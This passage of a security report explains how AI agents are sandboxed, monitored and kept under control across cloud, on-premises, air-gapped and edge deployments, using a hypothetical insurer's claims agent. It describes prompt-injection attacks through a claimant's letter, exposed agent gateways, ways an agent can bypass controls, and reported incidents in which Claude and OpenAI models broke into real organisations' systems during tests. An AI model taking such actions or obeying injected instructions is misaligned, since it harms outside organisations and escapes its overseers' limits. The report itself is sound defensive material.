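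Other counts are higher, mainly because of how researchers made them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. That total overstates how many servers were online at any moment, because 36% of the hosts appeared only once and a home computer whose address changes can be counted several times. The roughly 23,000 hosts that appeared more than 100 times accounted for three quarters of all sightings and give a better idea of the lasting problem.

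The number also seems to be growing. A search that found 1,139 servers in September 2025 found over 25,000 when insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated it in April 2026. Better indexing by the search engine explains part of the increase.

Nearly half of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study offered models that can request tool calls. Another program has to carry out each request, so a stranger can't necessarily run code on all of these hosts. But if such a program is connected and doesn't require a login, a visitor may be able to get internal documents just by asking for them.

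Cisco attributes such exposures to default settings, weak or missing authentication and poor network isolation. The insurer can put a gateway that requires a certificate in front of the model server and block every other route to the server. The insurer should then scan its public addresses from outside its network, because a later change to one setting could undo the protection.

### Air-gapped sites

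An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks, so a hijacked agent can't send data to the internet and a remote attacker can't log in. The agent also can't call a model in someone else's cloud, so it has to use one whose weights can be kept on site. Software updates, packages and models have to enter by a controlled route.

1. Staff download the file on a connected machine outside and check the publisher's signature.
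2. They scan it and test it on a separate copy of the system. A second person approves it.
3. Someone carries it in on a disk used for nothing else. The site can also use a data diode, a link whose hardware carries data in only one direction.
4. A machine inside checks the signature again and adds the file to an internal store, the only place from which sandboxes can install anything.

Podala Narasimha recommends the last step for connected clusters too, using signed container images that the cluster identifies by hash, so that nobody can swap in another image under the same name. This works without an internet connection.

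For air-gapped sites, delay in importing updates is usually a bigger problem than file size. A one-terabyte model crosses a one-gigabit-per-second data diode in about 2.2 hours, but if a site imports updates once a month, a fix waits 15 days on average before anyone inside can install it. The flaw is public during that time, and agents inside the site may be able to exploit it, so an air gap doesn't reduce the need for strong sandboxes.

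Remote attestation also needs imported data. The on-site verifier can check a chip's signature without a connection, but it needs the manufacturer's certificates and a current list of revoked ones. If the list is out of date, the verifier may accept a chip whose key has leaked.

Monitoring has to work without a cloud security service. The logs go to a collector inside the network, where on-site staff watch them, and new detection rules come in with the other updates. A second diode could copy the logs to an outside monitoring team. But a hijacked agent can write medical records into its own log entries, so the outgoing copy should contain only fixed fields, such as the time, the tool and whether the system allowed the call.

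The claims agent is poorly suited to an air gap, because claims have to come in every day and payments have to go out. A malicious instruction in a claimant's letter would cross the gap with the letter, since a virus scanner wouldn't flag an ordinary sentence. The agent could then add false payments to the list that someone carries across the gap each evening. The gap would keep the archive of records from leaking over the internet, but it would do little to prevent fraud. It would better suit an agent that searches ten years of old claims for signs of fraud and hands its findings to an investigator on site.

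### What changes for each resource

| | Cloud | On-premises | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Separate sessions from other tenants with virtual machines; restrict control-plane permissions | Patch firmware, drivers, hypervisor and kernel; keep spare machines | Patch from imported files; rely more on sandboxes while fixes wait |
| Memory | Use attested hardware if the provider's administrators must not read the data | Limit and record what the company's own administrators can read | Import certificates and withdrawal lists for attestation |
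| Storage | Choose the region and who holds the keys; delete what old sessions leave behind | Keep a copy at another site; give keys and storage to different people | Keep the second copy off the network too; account for every removable disk |
| Networks | Replace open defaults; cover every route out, including tools on the provider's servers | Divide flat networks; require a login on the model server | Inspect each transfer in both directions; look for forgotten modems and wireless links |
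| Physical protection | Check the provider's audit reports; pay for a second region | Supply guards, power, cooling and disk disposal | Also guard the transfer station and search people for devices |

### Is on-premises safer?

Li and colleagues argue that on-premises hosting removes some network exposure but increases the risk from insiders and incorrect settings, though they don't measure either effect. Many companies are less cautious and assume that an agent in their own building is safer than one in a cloud. That assumption depends on several beliefs that can be true or false independently.

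Fewer outsiders can connect to on-premises machines if the private network is well divided, but the Ollama counts show how easily one setting can open them to outsiders. The counts don't measure how common this mistake is, because they leave out every server whose owner secured it. The mistake also happens in the cloud. In the SentinelLABS study, the largest cloud providers hosted 32% of the exposed servers, the same share as home and telecom networks. Running a model server on a rented machine carries the same risk of a missing login as running it on an owned one.

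An organization that owns its machines does not share them with strangers, so no other tenant can attack it through timing leaks or by escaping its isolation. Renting a whole machine in the cloud removes most of these risks too. Neither arrangement would, for example, protect an insurer's personnel files from the insurer's own claims agent.

Companies that run agents on their own premises also expect that no provider can read their data. This is true only if the model runs on-premises too, since otherwise every document it reads goes to the model's developer. Even with a local model, the company's own administrators have the access that a provider's administrators would have had. The company may know its administrators better, but a large provider can more easily divide powerful roles among several people, and confidential computing can further restrict the provider's remote administrators.

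The weakest assumption behind on-premises deployment is that the owner will run the machines as well as a cloud provider would. This may be true of a bank with a large security team and a second data centre, but a medium-sized insurer with three administrators will probably patch firmware and notice intruders later than AWS would.

On-premises hosting is safer for an organisation that mainly worries about the cloud provider, the provider's government or other tenants, and has the staff to do the work the provider would otherwise do. For most others, a carefully configured cloud service is likely to be safer.

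The insurer in the example already runs its records database and payment system, so it has some of that staff. It could keep those two systems, the payment checker and the credential proxy in its own network, and put the tool sandbox beside them in a separate zone. The model can stay with a provider that accepts medical records by contract, as long as the tools return no more of each record than the model needs. Running the model itself would stop the insurer from sending record data to the provider, but it would need GPU servers at two sites and people who can patch them.

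## How requirements differ at the edge and on personal devices

Some agents have to work where a connection to a data centre is too slow or fails too often. Edge deployment means running an agent outside any data centre, on or near the device that produces its data. The insurer might run agents this way on four kinds of device.

| Device | Example at the insurer | Who can reach it | Main difficulty |
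|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or shop server | A computer in a clinic's back office that prepares claims | Staff, cleaners, patients | It has to restart unattended after a power cut |
| Robot or vehicle | A drone that photographs damaged roofs | Anyone near the spot where it lands | A wrong command can injure someone |
| Phone | An assessor's phone that drafts damage reports | Its owner, or a thief | Little memory and a small battery |
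| Personal computer | A programmer's laptop with a coding agent | Its owner, or a thief | The agent shares the owner's files and logins |

An attacker may get hold of any edge or personal device, and there is usually no guard or administrator nearby. These devices also lose their network connections more often than data centres do, and their power and memory are scarce. A phone with a 15 watt-hour battery can run a chip that draws 5 watts for three hours at most, and a model on a laptop competes for memory with everything else the owner has open.

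### Starting a device that nobody guards

Each protection on an edge device depends on the ones that started before it. The first is a hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that holds unchangeable code and a secret key that software can use but not read. Many laptops and servers have a separate security chip for some of this work, and phones have equivalents.

Secure boot then refuses to start unsigned software, as on a data-centre server. But it accepts anything with a valid signature, which can include a recovery tool that gives a thief a command line. Measured boot refuses nothing and instead records what started. Before each program runs, the previous one computes its hash and adds it to a register in the security chip:

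new value = hash(old value followed by the hash of the next program).

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program can't erase the record that it started.

The device can bind its disk key to this register, so that the security chip releases the key only if the expected software has started. A thief who moves the disk to another machine, or starts the clinic's computer from a USB stick, gets only encrypted data. But if the thief takes the whole computer and turns it on, the disk unlocks and the data sits behind a login screen. Phones and laptops can also require a PIN before they unlock the disk, but nobody is at the clinic to type one after a power cut at 3 am.

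The clinic's computer could instead fetch part of its disk key from the insurer's server at each start. If the computer is stolen, the insurer can block it so that it can't unlock its disk after a restart. But the computer will also stay locked if a power cut takes down the clinic's internet connection. That is probably an acceptable drawback for a machine full of medical records.

After start-up, the device sends its signed register values to a fleet server, which manages all the insurer's devices. The server can issue credentials to an up-to-date device, let an outdated one contact only the update service, and raise an alarm about an unknown one. Forough and colleagues stress that attestation is useful only if the verifier can interpret it, which gets harder with a mixed fleet. Three device models with four firmware versions each and five versions of the operating system make 60 combinations.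 With separate registers for firmware and the operating system, the verifier needs only 17 approved values, 12 for firmware and 5 for the operating system.

### Updates and revocation

Signed updates also need protection against downgrades, so the security chip keeps a counter that only goes up, and the device rejects any update with a version number below the counter.

1. The device checks the signature and installs the new version beside the old one.
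2. It prepares the disk key for the new version's register values. Otherwise the disk would stay locked after the restart.
3. It restarts and tries to contact the fleet server. If this fails, it goes back to the old version.
4. Once the new version works, the device raises the counter, and the old version can no longer start.

The insurer should update a few devices first, because a faulty update could otherwise require a technician at every clinic. The model and the agent's permission file need the same protection against downgrades, because an old permission file might allow payments the insurer has since forbidden.

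An attacker can also keep a device on an old version by blocking its connection to the update service. Each version should therefore have an expiry date, after which the device does only a few safe things until it gets an update. Automatic updates matter because owners often don't install updates themselves. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in July Censys counted nearly 114,000 internet-facing installations of n8n, a tool that connects agents to other software. About 77,000 had at least one recently disclosed critical flaw. Not all of these were edge devices, but owners of edge devices have even less help with updates.

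If someone steals a device, the fleet server can order it to erase itself. That works only if the device connects, which a thief can prevent by keeping it in a metal box. The insurer should therefore first cancel the device's credentials at the services that accept them.

### Why the model rarely fits in the protected area

Arm's TrustZone typically reserves tens of megabytes of memory for its secure area. This is enough for keys, fingerprint data and a small program that checks the agent's requests, but not for a capable language model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 4 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. With 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, its KV cache adds

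2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token,

or about 1 GB for 8,000 tokens. Reserving that much memory would leave little for the rest of the phone. The graphics or AI chip that runs the model also usually belongs to the normal area.

Arm's CCA can protect a whole virtual machine, so a large model could fit inside it if the device has enough memory. But CCA needs a newer chip, and many phones and edge devices have only TrustZone. On those phones, the operating system can normally read the model and the text it processes.

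The secure area can still protect the most dangerous action, signing payment orders. It could hold the signing key and use it only for amounts below a limit, after the assessor has given a fingerprint. A hijacked agent could not copy the key or exceed the limit. The agent could still request a wrong payment below the limit, and the assessor might approve it.

### Working without a connection

In a data centre, an agent's software can check with a policy server before allowing each action. A device without a connection can't, so the insurer has to decide in advance which actions the device may take offline.

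| Action | Without a connection |
|---|---|
| Read records already on the device | Allow until the local rules expire |
| Draft a report | Allow, and send it later |
| Order a payment | Save the request for the policy server to decide |
| Install software or widen permissions | Refuse |
| Stop a machine or land the drone | Always allow |

The device needs a signed copy of these rules that expires after a set time, perhaps three days. Once the copy expires, the device should only be able to stop machinery safely and reconnect. A thief could set the clock back to keep the rules valid, so the device needs a time source that ordinary software can't turn back. When the connection returns, the policy server has to check each saved payment against the current facts, because a clerk may have closed the claim while the device was offline.

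Developers sometimes give edge devices long-lived credentials so that the devices keep working through an outage. These credentials are useful for services in the same building, such as a clinic's appointment database. They also help if the server that issues credentials fails while other servers still work. They help less with remote services when the device loses its connection, because it can't reach those services and can get a new credential when the connection returns. A credential meant for local use can last as long as a plausible outage, provided that no remote service accepts it.

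A device has to store its logs until it reconnects. At 1 KB per entry and 10,000 entries a day, a month of logs takes 300 MB. If the space runs out, the agent should stop working rather than overwrite old entries. A separate program should write the log, because Pirch and colleagues found that most OpenClaw-type agents keep simple log files that a malicious add-on can overwrite. A thief can still destroy entries stored only on the device, so the device should upload them whenever it has a connection.

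### A stolen phone

Suppose the assessor's phone gets a new credential for the claims database at 9:00. A thief steals the phone at 9:10 while it is unlocked and downloads one claim file per second. The assessor reports the theft at 12:10. The number of files stolen depends on how long the credential lasts, how the phone renews it, and whether the database checks for cancellation or only for expiry.

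| Credential | Database checks for cancellation | Database checks only the expiry time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3 hours, 10,800 files | 23 hours 50 minutes, 85,800 files |
| 15 minutes, renewed automatically | 3 hours, 10,800 files | Up to 3 hours 15 minutes, 11,700 files |
| 15 minutes, renewed by fingerprint | 5 minutes, 300 files | 5 minutes, 300 files |

Shortening the credential's lifetime makes no difference by itself in the first column, because the thief has the phone, which keeps renewing the credential. It helps more if the thief has only copied the credential to another computer, because the copy stops working at 9:15 as long as the renewal key can't leave the phone's hardware.

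Asking for a fingerprint every 15 minutes would annoy the assessor and would be impossible on the drone or the clinic's computer. The claims database could instead give each device access only to the files it needs that day. If the assessor has eight visits, then in every row of the table the thief gets at most eight files from the database. None of this protects files already on the unlocked phone.

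### Agents that move machinery

If a model takes half a second to three seconds to answer, a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 to 15 metres before the agent can react to a person in its path. If a flight controller checks its sensors every 10 milliseconds, the drone moves only 5 centimetres between checks, although braking takes extra distance.

The agent should therefore choose what to photograph, and a separate safety controller should decide whether each movement is safe. The controller needs its own processor and sensors, and the agent must not be able to change the controller's settings. If the agent sends nothing for a few seconds, the controller makes the drone hover and then land. The insurer can test the separation by sending dangerous commands from the agent's computer and checking that the controller rejects them.

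Factories and power plants need the same separation for their operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In December 2025, the American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, with agencies from other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way in, keeping people responsible for decisions, and making sure the plant can run safely if the AI fails.

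An agent that only receives a copy of the sensor data can suggest a lower oven temperature, but a hijacker can't use it to operate the oven. An operator could still follow a bad suggestion. If the agent is allowed to change the temperature itself, the controller has to enforce a permitted range and a maximum rate of change, because an attacker could damage equipment by switching rapidly between two permitted values.

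Many plants have more basic security problems to fix before they add an agent. Censys (2026) found roughly 134,000 internet-exposed hosts running industrial control systems.

### An agent with the user's own permissions

A programmer normally runs a coding agent under their own user account. The operating system gives most file permissions to the account rather than to each program, so the agent can open whatever the programmer can. This includes private documents, keys for the company's servers and often the browser's session cookies. A session cookie shows a website that the user has already logged in, so a thief who copies one may not need the password. Disk encryption doesn't help, because the disk is unlocked while the programmer works.

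Some operating systems require the user's permission before a program can open certain folders. On a Mac, however, permission given to the terminal generally covers the programs started in it. Running the agent under a separate user account, with its own files and logins, is an easy improvement, although the agent still shares the kernel with the user's other programs. Isolation greatly affects what an attacker can do. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands succeeded on agents without isolation.

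### Why most coding agents run without a separate sandbox

*SideKernel*, published in October 2026, includes a survey of 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 (38%) ran the agent in an isolation environment, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 never had. The developer, Dimitrios Prasakis, recruited people from his professional network, a start-up community and a university security course, and a third of them worked in security. He therefore expects isolation to be less common among ordinary users.

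"Without a sandbox" may overstate the result, because seven of the 35 said the sandbox built into their coding agent was sufficient. If those seven had it switched on, about half of the sample ran the agent with no sandbox. The survey is too small and informal to give a reliable national or industry figure, but the reasons people gave are useful. Twenty-one of the 35 had never considered a sandbox, and 11 didn't know of a good one. Current and former sandbox users most often complained about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files.

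Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM for Macs, to remove these obstacles. Typing one command starts the microVM and opens the current folder inside it. The agent can change or delete anything in that folder, but needs the user's approval to get other files. A proxy on the Mac adds the user's Claude credentials to requests, so the credentials stay outside the microVM except briefly when the user first logs in there.

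Some of the convenient features create new risks. When the agent opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac, so a hijacked agent could offer a malicious service there. A "save" command inside the virtual machine keeps installed programs for later sessions, and a hijacked agent could presumably use it to plant a program in every later sandbox.

The user can also flip a switch that blocks all internet access except to Anthropic's servers. Tests of Anthropic's Cowork showed that an attacker's account on those servers can receive a user's files, so the proxy also has to reject other people's keys. SideKernel can't yet allow a few chosen sites while blocking the rest.

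Prasakis compared five sandboxes on 23 tests of whether a feature exists.

| | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel's developer designed the tests around the survey complaints and ran them himself on his own product. The tests count features and don't measure speed, ease of use or resistance to attack. SideKernel has had no formal security review, so the case for its security rests on the microVM design. Docker's product has better network controls, which matter more on a laptop with confidential code than image pasting does.

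### OpenClaw and the exposed gateway

OpenClaw takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Eykholt and colleagues describe a program called the gateway, which runs on the user's computer, receives the messages and calls the model. Users connect it to their files, mail and other accounts, so anyone who controls the gateway can misuse all of them. According to Li and colleagues, plugins run inside the gateway's process with its privileges.

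By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from its own computer. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use. *ASTELD* (2026) explains that gateways become public when people misconfigure Docker, move the gateway to a cloud machine, or choose to open it.

Counts of exposed gateways differ widely. Censys found 21,639 on 31 January 2026, and Sabin reports that its count had passed 54,000 by July. *ASTELD* cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, over 15,000 of them vulnerable to known attacks that let a stranger run code. In January, Censys searched for the title of the control panel's web page. A panel that a stranger can find may still be secure, as Sabin cautions, so the total exposed is a poor measure of how many an attacker could take over.

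An unprotected control interface can give an outsider access to the agent and the applications connected to it. MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who found hundreds of these interfaces exposed in January. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in OpenClaw's configuration file, then got administrator rights in the container by asking the agent through its chat window.

Keeping the gateway off the internet doesn't stop every remote attack. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw that took one click to exploit. When a user clicked a link containing a gateway address, OpenClaw's web page connected to that address without asking and gave the attacker the user's access token. With the token, the attacker could take over the assistant and run code on the computer. Gateways that accepted only local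 connections were vulnerable too, because the user's own browser made the connection.

Researchers reported many other flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 35.3% of reported weaknesses as access control problems, which include exposed interfaces and overly broad permissions, and 4.2% as network problems. Limiting what the assistant can reach is therefore at least as important as closing the port.

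Related projects try to isolate agents and their tools in different ways. Pirch and colleagues report that IronClaw runs many of its tools in small sandboxes, while Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default. NemoClaw puts the whole OpenClaw agent in a container and keeps credentials out of the agent's direct reach, but a malicious add-on can still replace a trusted tool inside the container.

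A careful home user can run OpenClaw on a spare computer or in a virtual machine, give it its own mailbox and connect to it through a tunnel. The insurer should block it on laptops that staff use for claims, because an assistant running under a clerk's account could open every claim file that the clerk can.

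## Who enforces each protection

The insurer can block OpenClaw on a clerk's laptop by itself because it manages the laptop. Most protections for the claims agent involve other organisations too. If the agent runs on Anthropic's managed service with a sandbox from the network company Cloudflare, Anthropic runs the agent's loop and Cloudflare supplies the sandbox and its egress control, according to Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents*. The insurer decides which sites the sandbox may contact. Each of the three may expect another to prevent a leak of medical records.

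### Four roles

Every protection needs someone to set the rule, someone to operate the enforcement point (the component that allows or blocks an action) and someone to check that it works. Someone also bears the loss if the protection fails.

Organisations often treat these roles as one. A provider that runs a firewall operates an enforcement point, but the firewall blocks nothing until somebody gives it a rule. An insurer can ban uploads of medical records in its security policy, but that rule does not stop uploads from a sandbox with open internet access. Microsoft assigns most security duties to whoever performs the task. This is a sensible way to decide who operates a control, but it does not establish who checks the work or who pays for a failure.

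| Actor | What it can enforce itself | What it has to leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Memory encryption, firmware signatures, attestation keys | Access to the building; all other software |
| Infrastructure provider | Separation of tenants, patches for the host, physical security | What a tenant's agent does with its permissions |
| Model developer | Training; filters on what goes into and comes out of the model | The tools and data that others connect |
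| Agent vendor | The harness, the list of tools, the default settings | The deployer's data and staff accounts |
| Deployer | Permissions, credentials, network rules, its own databases | Whatever happens inside the provider's machines |
| User | Which tasks and files the agent gets | Nearly all technical limits |
| Outside auditor | Nothing, since it only examines and reports | Fixing the faults it finds |

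One company can fill several of these roles. For customers who use all of its managed service, Anthropic is the model developer, the agent vendor and the sandbox provider.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, recommends addressing the security guidance for each layer to whoever controls that layer. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* also gives users a share of the responsibility, because the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. This makes sense for someone who connects an assistant to their own mailbox. In a company, an employee such as a claims clerk usually can't change what the agent may access, so most of the user's share belongs to the deployer.

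### The shared-responsibility model

Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. AWS calls its part security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure, and the customer's part security "in" the cloud, meaning what the customer does with it. The customer's part is smallest for a finished service and larger for rented machines. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* says that an organisation that uses only its own hardware is "100 percent responsible".

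Providers have extended this model to agents. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, AWS is responsible for its managed agent harness's microVMs, kernel patches, code and availability. The customer is responsible for permissions, network configuration, prompt injection and "security of commands executed in runtime sessions". Google Cloud also expects customers to monitor their own applications, report incidents to Google and use the latest versions of its software images.

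Agents make this division of responsibility harder to apply. The insurer is responsible for every command its agent runs, but its staff can't review the agent's code in advance as they could for an ordinary cloud service. So the insurer can meet this duty only by limiting what any command could do.

The vendor often chooses the sandbox as well. AWS's harness gives customers a microVM, and Anthropic's cloud service gives them a container. OpenAI says customers of its agent service control the computing environment only if they host it themselves. But customers who do so are responsible for everything inside it. Anthropic tells customers with their own sandboxes that its security boundary "stops at the sandbox", so they must keep tools from interfering with each other.

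A third difficulty is that the customer grants the permissions, and an agent can do great harm without exceeding them. If the claims agent is allowed to order payments and a hijacker uses it to order false ones, AWS's isolation has still worked as promised. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary of more than 80 responses to NIST's request for information, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both said existing US government definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

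Some customer duties are easy to overlook, such as filtering the extra settings that a calling program can pass to the model provider through AWS's harness. AWS forwards these settings unchanged, and one of them lets a caller send the signed request, including the session's credentials, to any address. If the insurer's claims website forwarded whatever settings a user's browser sent, a dishonest clerk could steal those credentials. AWS warns customers about this risk.

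Default network settings matter more, because they affect every customer who doesn't change them. OpenAI allows outbound access from its hosted sandboxes unless the customer disables it or lists up to 100 permitted hosts. AWS runs harness sessions on the public network by default, and environments created through Anthropic's API also allow open outbound access by default. In each case the provider enforces the network rules, but the customer has to supply a strict one. OpenAI lets a company do this once for the whole organization. The insurer's security team can save a template with a short list of permitted sites, and developers who start sessions from it can't widen the list.

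### Which controls can the agent avoid?

A control "that the agent can decline to invoke" is not effective, according to Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*. Suppose the claims agent is instructed to run a tool that checks whether a payment is legitimate before paying. A hijacked agent can skip the check, but it can't pay without it if the payment system accepts orders only from the program that performs the check. Similarly, if the agent can choose whether to use a sandbox for risky commands, a hijacked agent can run them outside it. Nvidia therefore recommends starting the whole agent inside the restricted environment.

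Many organizations think agents need at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model. The Technology Policy Institute lists Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike among those that told NIST this. Anthropic warns customers in its documentation on network settings that "model behavior is not a security control".

The table ranks enforcement points from the nearest to the agent to the furthest away.

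| Enforcement point | How an agent could get past it | What information it has about an action | Who usually operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | By not following it | The full text of the claim | Nobody, although the vendor and deployer write it |
| Agent program | By altering the program or acting through another route | The tool, its input and the earlier steps | Agent vendor |
| Operating system | By gaining administrator rights or exploiting the kernel | Files, processes and connections | Whoever manages the sandbox |
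| Hypervisor | By escaping from the virtual machine | Disk blocks and network packets | Infrastructure provider |
| Network proxy on another machine | By breaking into the proxy or finding another way out | The destination, and the content if it decrypts the traffic | Provider or deployer |
| Separate hardware | By exploiting its firmware or getting physical help | A few signals, keys or fixed limits | Chip maker or owner of the device |

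Nvidia considers the agent program a poor place to enforce a security guarantee because developers design many such programs to be modified, sometimes by plugins. The program is still a good place to steer the agent and record what it does.

A protection farther from the agent isn't necessarily stronger. A badly written proxy on another machine may be easier to defeat than a good hypervisor on the same one, and Anthropic's home-made proxy failed while its hypervisors held. The order can also change with the set-up, since a proxy on the same host as the agent is only as safe as that host's kernel.

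The service at the other end of a connection can also enforce a protection. When customers run OpenAI's agents in their own sandboxes, code that the agent writes can read the key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI. OpenAI accepts this, but its servers only let the key connect environments, and the agent can't change that limit.

Critics object that distant controls have little information about what an action means. A hypervisor can't distinguish a medical record from an invoice. A proxy may receive an order to pay a clinic 4,000 dollars, but the order doesn't show whether the patient had the operation. Blocking every unusual payment would make the agent useless, and allowing them all would stop no fraud. The agent has read the whole claim, so it is in the best position to notice that something is wrong.

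The usual reply is to divide the work among layers. The firewall only has to force every payment order through the payment checker, which has the claim and the insurer's rules. A filter can look for suspicious text before the agent reads it, as in Google's reference design for an agent that handles warranty claims, where a gateway sends each customer's message through a filter first. Because such filters make mistakes, Nvidia suggests using their risk scores only to reduce an agent's access, never to expand it.

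The reply holds as long as agents can't bypass the layer that interprets their actions. AWS notes that a gateway's checks protect an agent only if all traffic goes through the gateway, so the customer also has to make the agent's runtime reject direct calls. Even then, some harmful actions will pass every layer. If a doctor invoices for an operation that never happened and the documents are consistent, the agent and the payment checker may both fail to detect the fraud. Nvidia concedes that a policy can be wrong even if the infrastructure enforces it perfectly.

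### One leak in five arrangements

Suppose a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter makes the claims agent read other people's medical records and send them to an attacker's website, one record per second. How the insurer hosts the agent determines who could have blocked the transfer, who is likely to notice it first and who has to respond.

| Arrangement | Who could have blocked it | Who would probably see it first | Who must act |
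|---|---|---|---|
| Finished service | The vendor, with egress rules; the insurer, by giving the agent fewer records | The vendor, if it monitors traffic | The vendor stops the agent; the insurer cuts its access to the records |
| Managed runtime | The insurer, by setting a strict list that the provider enforces | The insurer, if it has turned on network logs | The insurer stops the session and cancels credentials; the provider helps if its isolation failed |
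| Rented machines | The insurer, with its own proxy and the provider's firewall | The insurer, from logs in its own account | The insurer, which can also shut down the machine |
| Own data centre | The insurer's network team | The insurer's monitoring staff, or nobody | The insurer |
| Edge device | The insurer, with rules on the device and limits at the records database | The database administrators, since the device may upload its logs late | The insurer cancels the device's credentials; the user reports anything unusual |

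The insurer could have reduced the damage in every arrangement, because it always decides which records the agent can access. With a finished service, this may be its only technical control. If the agent can open only the files for the current claim and a few anonymised cases, the attacker gets little even if the vendor left the network open.

A customer that runs agents on virtual machines in its own AWS account has more to do but can also see more. According to AWS, the customer can inspect the machines, record their network traffic and apply its company-wide restrictions. Those restrictions don't affect one role, which AWS keeps for deleting and cleaning up resources. AWS also says that a customer that gives an agent administrator rights on such a machine is responsible for everything the agent does there.

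The organisation that sees a leak first often can't stop it, or doesn't realise how serious it is. Suppose the vendor of a finished service notices the transfer after five minutes. The attacker gets 300 records if the vendor can suspend the agent at once, but 29,100 if the vendor only emails the insurer and nobody reads the message for eight hours. The insurer should agree in advance that the vendor may suspend the agent without asking, and give the vendor a phone number that someone answers at night. The insurer should also be able to cut the agent off from the records database without the vendor's help.

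Delays also happen inside a single company. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication by its models as early as late May 2026. Nobody escalated the issue, and OpenAI did not disclose the break-in at Hugging Face until July.

### When everyone thinks someone else closed the network

In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Another company, Irregular, ran the test environments. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)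 attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which neither noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records.

Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems. In four of the six, Claude couldn't reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack and attacked a real company with the same name instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

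Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Claude didn't need an unknown software flaw to get out, unlike the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. Irregular confirmed in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had "unintentionally" made internet access available. CyberScoop reported that the affected tests also included an OpenAI model, so a fault at one supplier affected two developers. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident, also in Irregular's tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company found no other incidents as serious in the 481 million transcripts it scanned.

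Anthropic intended to prohibit internet access, but stated the rule only in a prompt. Irregular operated the environment, where nothing enforced the rule. Neither company tested the connection before the runs or monitored it closely enough during them. Three outside organisations bore the loss, and the two that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything. The earliest attacks took place in April, so the gap went undiscovered for about three months.

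Telling Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access probably made things worse, because Claude mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has asked partners that test models with reduced safeguards to commit to several practices, including checking before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed and monitoring it in real time.

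The insurer could end up in the same position with three parties. Suppose a small vendor builds the claims agent on a large provider's managed runtime and sells it to the insurer. The provider's terms make its customer, the vendor, responsible for network configuration, but the vendor assumes that an insurer with medical records will have its own firewall. The insurer has read on the provider's security page that the service supports strict network rules, and assumes that the vendor has turned them on. As a result, the sandbox can contact any site, even though nobody has lied or broken a contract.

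Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem* describes similar confusion in ordinary IT services and quotes the familiar excuse "I thought you handled that". The insurer can avoid this by listing every protection and naming one person who sets the rule, one who operates the control and one who tests it, so that gaps are easy to spot. For the network, the tester should try to reach a forbidden site from inside the sandbox, including through name lookups and the vendor's own web tools, before the agent starts work and after every change.

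### Checking someone else's enforcement

The insurer can't test everything itself. It has no access to the provider's hypervisors, for example, and no provider would let every customer inspect its buildings. So the insurer has to combine several kinds of evidence, which prove different things and go out of date at different speeds.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open | When it goes stale |
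|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Who has promised to do what, and who owes money if they fail | Whether anyone is doing it | When the service or the terms change |
| Certificates and audit reports | That an outsider examined certain controls in certain services | Everything outside the scope, including the customer's settings | Months after the period it covers |
| Penetration test | That particular attackers could or couldn't get through one version | Attacks they didn't try | At the next significant change |
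| Attestation | Which software started on which hardware | Later changes in memory; faults in approved software | After start-up; when the approved version changes |
| Customer-held logs | What happened on the connections and systems they cover | Anything they don't record | Continuously current, but only after the event |

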